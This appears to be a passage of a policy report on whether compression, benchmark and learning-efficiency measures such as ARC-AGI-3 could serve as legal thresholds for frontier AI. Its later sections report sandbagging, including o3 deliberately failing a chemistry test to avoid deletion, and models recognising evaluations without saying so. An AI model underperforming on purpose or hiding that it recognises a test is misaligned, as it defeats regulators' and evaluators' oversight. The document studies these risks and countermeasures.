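P is the number of parameters in billions. Compressed size falls from 8.5% at 1 billion parameters to 7.0% at 10 billion. If the curve continues beyond the largest model tested, which had about 36 billion parameters, it falls only from 6.2% at 100 billion to 5.8% at 1 trillion. That 0.4-point drop is not much larger than the curve's typical error of 0.29 points. The floor of 5.33% is also uncertain, because fitting the curve only to the best model of each size gives 5.02%. The measure may therefore separate small models well and frontier models poorly.

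Differences in size account for much of the correlation. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) held size constant in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, and the correlation disappeared. They trained 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned each on several kinds of task, and compared them in pairs. The version that predicted text better also did better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Some versions were trained to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token, which helped them after fine-tuning but hurt their compression scores, so the result may be less extreme for models trained in the usual way.

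Small changes to training or model design can also lower a model's loss but make it perform worse on later tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a model with a loss of 2.71 did noticeably better after fine-tuning than an otherwise similar model with a loss of 2.61. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports cases where a model design with lower training loss did slightly worse on later tasks. Compression is least reliable for ranking models of similar size and date, which a legal trigger has to do.

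### Choosing the text

Tan and colleagues' results show how much the choice of text matters. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which have almost the same number of parameters. A lower percentage means better compression.

| Text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| News | 8.01 | 8.61 |
| English fiction | 9.89 | 10.21 |
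| Mathematics papers | 6.36 | 6.15 |
| C++ code | 3.94 | 3.63 |
| Average of all 14 categories | 6.79 | 6.80 |

The two models are nearly tied overall, but Llama does better on news and fiction and Qwen on mathematics and code. After Tan and colleagues removed overall differences between models, a model's result on code was almost no help in predicting its result on news. Averaging many kinds of text helps for the same reason that averaging many benchmarks does, but the regulator still has to decide how much of each kind to include. Huang and colleagues also found that the link between compression and benchmark scores weakened considerably when the text did not match the subject, as when they compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages.

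The length of each piece of text also matters, because models predict better when they have seen more of a document. For Qwen3-8B, compressed size on scientific papers was 1.7 points lower at 16 to 32 kilobytes into a document than at 1 to 2 kilobytes, a larger difference than that between Alibaba's newer 2-billion and 35-billion-parameter models on the same kinds of paper. A law would have to fix the length, as Huang and colleagues did by giving every model at most 1,900 tokens at a time.

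Choosing text still takes less judgment than writing an exam, because a program can collect it from published sources. But the score counts all bits equally, including those that encode names, dates and turns of phrase. Suppose a mathematical proof takes 1,200 bits to encode, and the one step that requires insight takes 10 of them. A model that predicts this step with near certainty saves less than 1% of the total, while a model that has only learned the author's style may save more. A dangerous new skill could therefore have little effect on the score.

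### Keeping the text out of training

A model can encode text it has memorised in almost no bits. In Tan and colleagues' test, Google's Gemma-4-31B had the best (lowest) average, 6.00%, and a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters had 6.24%. If the Qwen model had memorised just 5% of the text in every category, its average would have fallen to about 5.93%, ahead of Gemma. Practical measures do not penalise memorisation, so they rely on new text.

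Tan and colleagues therefore collect newly published text for each round of testing. They acknowledge that some risk remains, because a new page may copy an old one and developers don't always disclose when they stopped collecting training data. The text also becomes less useful once it is public, since the next generation of models may train on it.

A fixed threshold is hard to apply to new text, because one year's sample may be harder to predict than the last. A score of 0.50 bits per character could then represent different levels of capability in different years. The regulator would have to run a reference model on each new sample and set the threshold relative to its score. Even then, a model trained more recently has an advantage on news text, because its training data covers more recent events, such as an official taking office or two companies merging.

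Text written by AI is another difficulty. Xuyang and colleagues excluded code that models had written or processed, because it could favour the family of models that produced it. A regulator would likewise have to exclude AI-written text from the open web, where it is now common and often unlabelled.

### The effect of post-training

Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training, makes a model more useful but usually worse at predicting ordinary text. Training that makes helpful answers more likely lowers the probability the model assigns to the words a novelist or an angry forum user would write next. A word whose probability drops from 20% to 5% takes two more bits to encode.

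Huang and colleagues tested only base models (those that have not been post-trained) because they do not regard fine-tuned models as general-purpose compressors. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared six base models with their chat versions. It found that how well a model predicted text in a subject tracked its expertise in that subject among the base models, but was not a reliable guide among the chat versions. Yuan, Shao and Li (*Information Capacity*, 2025) found that post-training worsened compression of plain text. Conversely, in *zip2zip++* (2026), an extra stage of training on raw text improved a model's predictions but lowered its reasoning scores after instruction training.

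If a law applied its threshold to finished products, a developer could make a model more capable and see its compression score get worse. Testing the base model would solve this problem and let developers track the score during pre-training, months before release. They could not measure it before training begins, but they could forecast it from smaller models.

A compression score for the base model doesn't reflect anything the developer does afterwards. DeepSeek built V3 and the stronger reasoning model R1 from the same base model, so both would have the same score. The Qwen model that learned mathematics from R1's answers would also keep its earlier score. Compression is worse than training compute here, since laws such as SB 53 at least count the operations used in reinforcement learning.

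The line between the two stages is also unclear. Xuyang and colleagues note that some developers mix instruction data into pre-training, which raises benchmark scores. Some developers never release a base model. A law would have to specify which version to test and require developers to keep a copy of it.

### Reasoning, tools and whole systems

The usual compression test requires a model to assign a probability to each token as it arrives, without writing notes, looking anything up or running a program. The test therefore does not measure how much better a system does when it can reason about a problem for an hour.

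Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, extend the measure to a model together with its tools. They count the bits a sender must supply for the whole system to reconstruct something. In their simplest experiment, a small model needed 2.877 bits per byte to encode text reversed line by line, but only 0.742 when it had a tool that reversed text.

Other tools also greatly reduced the number of bits needed. A program that listed the legal moves in chess reduced the record of a game from 9.83 to 6.55 bits per move. Relevant documents reduced the encoding of the answer to a factual question from 24.5 bits to 6.2. The model's own loss on ordinary text was the same throughout, so a trigger based on that loss would not have detected these gains.

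Measuring success in bits can also show progress that is not visible in a pass rate. If a tool raises a system's chance of success from 2^(−100) to 2^(−10), the system still fails nearly every time, but encoding a success takes 90 fewer bits. A regulator might therefore detect progress toward a dangerous skill before any system could use it reliably.

But the extended measure is much less task-free, because the tester must choose what the system should reconstruct, which tools it has and what counts as close enough. When Qin and Zhang asked for stories with the same meaning instead of the same words, the number of bits needed per story rose as they made the standard stricter. It also fell from 292 to 128 when they let the system try 64 summaries instead of one. A law would have to specify all of this, including the amount of computation. The experiments so far are also small.

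### Models that write the program

Many commercial systems return only text, without the probabilities needed to calculate bits per character. Some kinds of model do not produce exact probabilities for a text. Diffusion language models, for example, refine a whole passage over several steps and usually give only an upper limit on the number of bits. A compression threshold would need a substitute measure for such systems.

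*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asks a model to write the shortest program that outputs a given sequence of data. The tester runs the program, checks that the output matches exactly, and measures the program's length. In one example, a sequence of 74 numbers takes up 592 bits. Because the sequence contains runs such as 110, 113, 116, a 320-bit program can generate it, whereas a language model with arithmetic coding needs 416 bits. The test comes close to the theory, because the length of the shortest possible program is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. The test also lets a system reason before it answers.

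Yoran and colleagues tried the test on 128-byte pieces of text, audio and DNA. GPT-4o's programs failed to reproduce the data about 40% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B's about 78%. The correct programs were longer on average than gzip's output, and in a sample of correct programs, more than 95% of those written for real data mostly just repeated the data. Today's best models write much better code, so these failure rates are probably out of date. But real recordings and texts may have few patterns that a short program can express, in which case even a very capable model would find little.

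Computer-generated sequences do contain such patterns, and a regulator could produce an unlimited supply. Yoran and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a million examples from their own generator. It solved 92.5% of new sequences from that generator, while GPT-4o solved 44.7%. However, the trained model solved almost none of the real data. A threshold based on the generated sequences would have covered this small, specialized model before GPT-4o.

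## Measures of transfer and learning efficiency

The small model trained on generated sequences outperformed GPT-4o because of heavy practice, which a final score does not show. Measures of transfer and learning efficiency account for that practice.

### Chollet's definition

The software engineer François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can reach high skill at almost any task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. In simplified form, his formula for one task is

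Efficiency = S × G / (P + E)

S is the skill the system reaches. G is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples do not teach. P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system started with, and E is the share it learned from experience. The full formula averages over many tasks and courses of training.

A tester can measure S directly and approximate E by counting examples or attempts. But Chollet defines G and P using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

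The ranking of two systems can depend on the missing value of P. Suppose both reach full skill (S = 1) on a task where G is 0.5, the first with 0.1 from experience and the second with 0.4. If both started with P = 0.1, their efficiencies are 2.5 and 1, so the first is the better learner. If the first started with P = 0.8 instead, its efficiency is 0.56 and the second is the better learner. A tester who sees only the systems' experience can't tell which case is true.

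A regulator may not need to separate a model's reasoning ability from its prior knowledge. A model that quickly learns a new way to attack networks is equally dangerous whether it reasons well or already knew many similar attacks. The distinction matters more if the regulator wants to predict how the model will handle something entirely new.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning. How dangerous a model is also depends on more than how efficiently it learns. A trigger based only on learning could miss a model that can already break into networks, because that model has no need to learn how.

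### Learning curves

Simpler measures leave out G and P and use a learning curve, which shows a system's success rate after each round of practice. In this invented example, two systems practise the same unfamiliar game for six rounds.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| System B | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |

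Both systems would score 90% on an exam after the last round. One measure that separates them is the number of rounds each needs to reach a set level. A reaches 80% in two rounds and B in five. Another is the area under the curve, which here is the average success rate, 82% for A and 50% for B.

Both measures depend on the tester's choices. If the set level were 95%, neither system would have a result. If the test ran for 20 rounds and both systems stayed at 90%, the averages would be 88% and 78%, and most of the difference would disappear.

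The area is also larger for a system that could already play. A third system that scored 90% in every round would have the largest area without having learned anything. Subtracting each system's first-round score would fix this, but it would also rank B above A (average gains of 40 and 32 points), because A did so much of its learning in the first round.

### The three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI, a series of tests Chollet began in 2019, is the closest implementation of his idea. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs it. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the three versions of the tests differ.

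| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Problem | Find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, from a few examples | The same, but with several steps or interacting rules | Work out and win a game that comes with no instructions |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes per solved game |
| Score | Puzzles solved | Puzzles solved | Actions used, compared with people |

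For years, bigger language models trained on more text did little better on ARC-AGI-1 than the winner of a 2020 contest, which solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% by training further on the puzzles during the test. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, then made rapid progress too. The best argument for regulators to use such a measure is that scores stayed low while training compute grew enormously, then rose when developers found a new method.

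Models went from the release of ARC-AGI-2 to nearly perfect scores on it in less than two years. ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model it had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November 2026.

All three versions keep some problems hidden so that developers can't train on them. Version 3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden games, which risks a leak because the games must be sent to the developers' servers. It guards the other 55 more closely and uses them for its contest. It also made the hidden games harder than the public ones, with different mechanics.

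### Counting actions

In version 3, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It has to discover what these do and how to win. For each level it completes, its score is

Level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number a typical successful person took. The foundation gives later levels more weight, from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, and limits the credit for beating people.

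Suppose people need 20 actions on each of five levels. A system takes 20 on each of the first two and 40 on each of the next two, and fails the last. Its level scores are 100%, 100%, 25%, 25% and 0%, and its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) / 15, or 32%. If the foundation ignored efficiency and gave full credit for each completed level, with the same weights, the score would be 67%.

Actions spent learning the rules also count, for both people and machines. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) analyses the resulting trade-off between speed and depth. An agent that explores too little won't understand the level, while one that explores too much loses points, and loses them faster because of the squaring.

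The human baseline is less reliable than it appears in the formula. Ten members of the public tried each game, and h is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished the level. A game qualified if two of the ten solved it completely, so the baseline on a hard level may depend on two people. If one took 20 actions and the other 30, using the second person as the baseline instead of the first would make a slow system's score 2.25 times as high.

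*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous contest, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. But in Chollet's terms, an action count approximates only experience (E). It leaves out prior knowledge and the computation a system uses between moves. Because that computation is not limited, the test is expensive. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's best run under the foundation's standard setup cost $26,098, over four times the $6,000 limit for the six benchmarks in Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal.

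### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation released version 3 in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that Opus 4.6's successor and GPT-5.5 still scored below 1% that spring. ARC Prize's list shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra followed on 2 September with two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

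The two scores come from different test harnesses. In the standard one, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. In the other, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features its developer designed for it. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

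Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives later results on both harnesses. The table combines them with ARC Prize's figures.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 80% | 97.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for promoting the higher figure for GPT-6. The criticism is partly fair if the aim is to compare models on equal terms. But memory is part of learning, and the people who set the baseline could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness with reasoning switched off, well above its best score on the standard harness with reasoning switched on. The standard harness therefore partly measures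 how well a model takes notes. A regulator who wants to know what customers can do with a model should look at the higher score.

The choice of harness can also change the ranking. A threshold of 75% on the standard harness would cover Claude Fable 5.2 but not GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra does slightly better when both models can use their own memory features.

### What the speed means for a fixed threshold

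The best score rose from almost nothing to almost the maximum in just over five months. Chollet had expected this to take about a year, according to his post quoted on Hacker News. A U.S. agency that proposed a threshold on the day of the release might still have been reading public comments when the test stopped distinguishing the leading models. Even updates every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, would have come too late.

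If a legislature had set the threshold at 10% in March, no model would have met it until Claude Opus 5 in late July. By 20 November, ten of the releases on ARC Prize's list would have met it, six of them with scores above 95%. The threshold would also have missed GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a listed score of 7.78%. As OpenAI points out, that model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, so a low score on this test did not show that a model was weak.

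The list also has no version 3 scores between 35% and 72%, so any threshold in that range would divide the listed models the same way, and small measurement errors would rarely change a model's classification. To explain the gap, ARC Prize says it had expected models to solve games by using far more actions than people, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Most models therefore understand either few of the games or nearly all of them.

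The test also separates models that score similarly on version 2. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on version 2 and 2.55% on version 3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. Some of the gap on version 3 may be due to the harness, which the list does not specify for each score. Still, a difference this large suggests that testing interactive learning provides information that static puzzles do not.

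The gap in the scores is unlikely to last, because cheaper systems are catching up. In December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a score of 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The system combined software built for these tests with an open model compressed to run on a single graphics card. A rule with a 70% threshold, which in September seemed to cover only a few frontier laboratories, would soon have applied to individual researchers.

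A score of 100% means that a system learns these games with about as few actions as a typical successful person. That meaning is stable, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index uses arbitrary units. Like other saturated benchmarks, the test can still show that a model has reached this level, but it can't distinguish between later models. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, but a law that always referred to the latest version would let a private organisation decide whom the law covers.

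### How far the test is task-free

A regulator using ARC-AGI would not need to list the skills it fears, but people still write every problem and decide what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small game studio for ARC-AGI-3. Its designers produced 414 candidate games, and the final sets contain 135. Because people had to be able to solve each one, the test can't reveal abilities that people lack.

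The designers allowed only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry, basic physics, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They excluded language, numbers and cultural symbols. This makes the test fairer to systems with different training, but nothing in it resembles a computer network or a laboratory. Such limits are consistent with Chollet's definition, which measures intelligence only over a stated range of tasks, and with his recommendation to compare general AI with people.

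The foundation checks that its games differ from one another by comparing the length of one program that solves two games with the combined length of two separate solutions. If the separate solutions take 400 lines each and a joint program takes 400 or fewer in total, the games are probably too similar. This check can't establish that a game is new to a particular model, because that depends on everything in the model's training data.

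There is evidence that earlier versions of ARC-AGI were no longer new to models. ARC-AGI stores colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The foundation gave Gemini 3 a puzzle without naming the test or explaining the code, and the model's reasoning still matched the numbers to the right colours. The foundation concludes that puzzles of this kind were well represented in the training data. A model trained on millions of similar puzzles may need to learn very little during the test, so its score reflects P much more than E.

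Researchers can come close to accounting for all of a system's prior knowledge only if the system is very small. Nobody can do this for a model trained on trillions of tokens. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about 1,000 puzzles. All of the model's prior knowledge is in its design and those puzzles, and an outsider could inspect both. It scored 44% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

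### Learning during a session and by fine-tuning

A system can learn a new task by keeping information in its context (the text available to it) or by changing its parameters. A law based on learning efficiency would have to specify which kind of learning, because the same model may be good at one and poor at the other.

Frieder's agents for version 3 learned only in the first way. They tested guesses about a game with short runs of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Their parameters did not change in response to the test games. GPT-6 Astra similarly took notes, using a compact notation it invented for the objects and moves in each game.

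How much a system learns this way depends heavily on the software around the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened and use it to plan. This raised scores to about 99% on the easier public games in July, while the best score on the hidden games was still below 8%. When a game went badly, they reran it with a stronger model and kept the better score. A legal test of learning on first contact would have to count the actions in both attempts.

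Software written for particular games may not help with others. The foundation tested one such harness, from Duke University, with Claude Opus 4.6. The score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. A measure therefore needs to average over many hidden games, since the same system could score very high or very low on a single game.

The second way of learning, changing the parameters, has produced strong results on the static puzzles. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes systems that learned about a task only during the test and beat pre-trained models. One 2025 contest winner, CompressARC, trained on a single puzzle at a time and looked for the shortest description of it, an approach that links learning efficiency to the minimum description length principle. According to *Explore Before You Solve*, CompressARC solved between 20% and 34% of version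 1.

A regulator could measure how efficiently a model learns by fine-tuning it on 10, 100 and then 1,000 examples of an unpublished task and plotting its success. By the six-operations formula, one pass over 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or under two chip-hours. Someone would still have to write the examples and mark the answers, so the measure would be no more task-free than an ordinary benchmark. But it would show how easily a user could teach the model a skill it lacks, which matters most for models with published weights because anyone can fine-tune them.

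## How each measure could be gamed

A legal trigger gives developers a reason to want low scores, but they still need high scores to attract customers. A developer would therefore benefit from showing customers one result and the regulator a lower one. Most research on gaming AI tests is about inflated scores, so it covers only part of what a regulator needs to know.

A developer can make a model's score too low by changing the model, for example by training it to do badly on the test, or by testing it weakly, with poor prompts, few tools or too little time. A model may also underperform on its own, perhaps without its developer knowing. Fines may deter developers from cheating, but they don't prevent this kind of underperformance.

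### Real and apparent losses of capability

Suppose two developers each have a model with an index of 1.37 on Hobbhahn and colleagues' four tests, above the rule's threshold of 0.99. One developer removes most of the advanced science from its training data and retrains the model. The other trains its model to answer some of the exam's science questions wrongly. Both indexes fall to 0.97, so the rule covers neither model. But only the first developer's customers get a model that is worse at science than before.

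Avoiding the duties does no harm if the developer has made the model less capable, because the rule exempts less capable models. If the developer has lowered only the score, a model as capable as those the rule covers reaches the public without the safeguards. A measure is therefore hard to game if lowering it means giving up a lot of real capability.

Even a real loss of ability is harmless only if it affects the abilities that make a model dangerous. A developer could lower its model's average score by making it worse at history without weakening its hacking skills. The loss also has to be one that a user can't reverse with an hour of fine-tuning.

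### What it costs to lower each measure

| Measure | A cheap way to lower the result | Capability lost | Could the model do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Distil a stronger model | Little | No |
| Benchmark suite | Answer some questions wrongly | None | Yes |
| Effective empowerment | Do little during the test | None | Yes |
| Compression | Report less confident predictions | None | Unlikely for a base model |
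| Learning efficiency | Take unnecessary actions | None | Yes |

Training compute is the only one of these measures that a model can't affect, because training ends before anyone tests the model. A developer can still reach the same capability with less compute. It could also use the 30% tolerance in the European guidelines to report 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 0.98 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. To hide much more than that, it would have to lie about how many chips it used and for how long.

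How much performance a developer would have to give up to game a benchmark suite depends on how far the model is above the threshold. A model 0.1 above it on the four-test index needs to lose only one percentage point on each test, which customers would hardly notice. A model that gets 95% on every test would have to fall to about 61% on all of them. Even if it failed GPQA-diamond completely, its index would be 1.29, still above the threshold. But the staged version of the proposal removes this protection, because it ends the testing as soon as a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, so one low score would be enough to avoid the trigger.

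An agent can lower its effective empowerment score by holding back, because the measure depends only on what the agent did during the test. Song and colleagues illustrate low empowerment with an agent stuck in a loop, but an agent that chooses to stay in the loop would produce the same record as one that can't leave. A developer could also lower the score sharply by testing the agent in a weak setup. In their grid game, leaving out the instruction to reason first cut the score to almost nothing, and any customer could add that instruction back.

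Small distortions are enough to game a compression measure. Suppose a developer's software reported each probability 10% lower than the model had calculated and spread the remainder thinly over all the other tokens. Each token would take −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15, more bits to encode. At 4.5 characters per token, that is 0.03 bits per character, more than the gap of about 0.02 between the Gemma and Qwen models that Tan and colleagues compared. Customers would see no difference, because the most likely word would stay the same. A regulator could estimate a distortion this simple from a sample of text and reverse it, but a subtler one would be harder to undo.

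A base model is unlikely to deliberately worsen its own compression score. Pre-training rewards predicting text, so if a model held back, training would adjust its parameters until it stopped.

A system can lower its score on a measure of learning efficiency by wasting effort, and still succeed at the tasks. Under the ARC-AGI-3 formula, a system that could match people on every level would score 25% if it took twice as many actions as they did, and 11% if it took three times as many, but it would still win every game. A regulator could guard against this by recording how many games a system wins as well as its score.

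### Models that sandbag

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, has already occurred in experiments. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 chemistry test given to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but submitted answers that earned a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. A legal trigger is similar because a high score has consequences for the model. Laws are also public, so future models may learn about the threshold from their training data.

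Test results for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, differ between models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a summary of the tests for deceptive behaviour that Apollo runs for AI companies, reported sandbagging in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, but low rates in a near-final version of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These tests give models a motive to underperform, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would do so on an ordinary exam.

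Stronger models are better at underperforming on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took MMLU normally and were then told to aim for particular lower scores. The models most prone to sandbag were those that reasoned well and followed instructions closely, which are also the models a frontier law is meant to cover.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could catch a sandbagging model. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had odd habits meant to confuse the testers.

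A second team spent 160 hours reading the models' answers, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and mislabelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

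The same study had much more success restoring the hidden ability by training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, which brought back its full performance every time. This training also raised the scores of some honest models, so an increase did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a regulator applying a threshold doesn't need that proof, only the model's true score. The regulator could give every model the same brief training, including the reference model used to set the threshold.

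Training worked only when the example came from the same kind of test. Taylor and colleagues also warn that the abilities of a model with a password may be easier to restore than those of a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. They add that developers could cause sandbagging by accident if they try to remove a dangerous ability but only hide it. A trigger based on the restored score would cover that case without requiring proof of intent.

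### Models that recognise a test

A model has to recognise tests to underperform only on them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest did best. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. The figures also don't show whether a model would act on what it noticed.

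Evaluators often look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR, an evaluation group, used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in this conclusion.

This method fails if models notice tests without mentioning it. O'Brien cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Too much disclosure is also a problem. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Opus 4.6, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, in which the evaluator considered its tests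 unreliable because the model mentioned being tested so often. How often a model mentions a test therefore seems to depend heavily on the test.

Evaluators can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, scoring above 70% on the scale used for Li and colleagues' results. A regulator could use such a classifier to find out which of its tests a model recognises, and give the results of those tests less weight.

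### Contaminated tests

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers have entered a model's training data. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official solution or exact problem details for some of the benchmark's programming tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI then investigated that benchmark too.

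*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared models' results on 89 programming tasks with their results on modified versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, a difference of about 12 tasks, although some of the modified tasks may have been harder. The study also found base models that could reproduce complete benchmark questions and answers.

Contamination raises scores, so its direct effect is to make a capability trigger cover models it shouldn't. But it also makes the trigger easier to evade, because a model that has memorised a test can distinguish the test's questions from customers' questions, and so could do badly only on the test.

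Under a rebuttable presumption, a developer whose model was above the threshold could argue that the model had memorised the test and was less capable than it seemed. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is reliable across all types of contamination and levels of access to the model. The outcome of many such disputes would therefore depend on which side had the burden of proof.

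New or secret questions are the obvious remedy. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of the useful information in an ageing benchmark comes from the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked, so a regulator might learn more from a hundred new questions of the right difficulty than from thousands of old ones.

Task-free measures can be contaminated too. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that one copy of a mathematics test in the training data lowered a model's error below the level the researchers had estimated for unlimited compute. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the effect may differ for frontier models. For transfer measures, *ARC Prize 2025* warns of a new form of contamination, in which extensive knowledge of a type of puzzle, gained in training, lets models do well on new examples of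 it.

### Three countermeasures

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several ways to stop developers from lowering their models' scores. The first relies on reputation, since a bad result on a well-known test makes a model look weak to customers. This should deter a developer whose model is far above the threshold, since its score would have to fall a long way, but not one whose model needs to lose only a point or two.

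A low score also hurts a developer's reputation only on tests that customers care about. Once a test is saturated, a developer can advertise its results on newer tests and let its score on the test the law uses drop. Hardly anyone chooses a model for its bits per character or its empowerment, so a low score on those would not hurt a developer's reputation. ARC-AGI is an exception among measures close to task-free, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported results on it in 2025. A law could strengthen this deterrent by requiring developers to publish the score it uses beside the ones they advertise.

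Hobbhahn and colleagues would also ban developers from training on the test questions to raise or lower a score, and would rely on whistleblowers and statistical analysis to enforce the ban. Existing statistical tools mainly detect inflated scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), for example, looks for inflation by comparing results across benchmarks. A regulator could use the same comparison to find suspiciously low scores. But models also differ in their strengths for innocent reasons, as Claude models do on tests with images, so an odd pattern would justify an investigation but not a penalty.

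Hidden questions would give stronger evidence. Suppose a model can answer half of the 198 questions on GPQA-diamond, but its developer has trained it to score 38%. The regulator writes 200 new questions of the same difficulty, and the model scores 50% on those. Chance typically produces a gap of about 5 points between two tests of this size, so a 12-point gap would stand out but a 3-point gap would not. This method also fails against a model that recognises tests in general, because it would do badly on the hidden questions too.

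The third proposal deals with weak testing. If the regulator gets a substantially better result using the methods the developer says it used, the regulator's score prevails. This works well for question-and-answer tests, for which the proposal specifies the prompting and the number of runs. Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that weak testing is harder to detect when a model has to use tools.

Their wording also has a gap, because it limits the regulator to the developer's own methods. GPT-6 Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness than with the one adapted to it. A developer that openly reported only the lower result would be safe under this rule, since the regulator would get about the same score by repeating the test. The rule would be stronger if the regulator could use any method available to customers. The regulator would still need the brief training that Taylor and colleagues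 tried, because a sandbagging model would do as badly in the regulator's tests as in the developer's.

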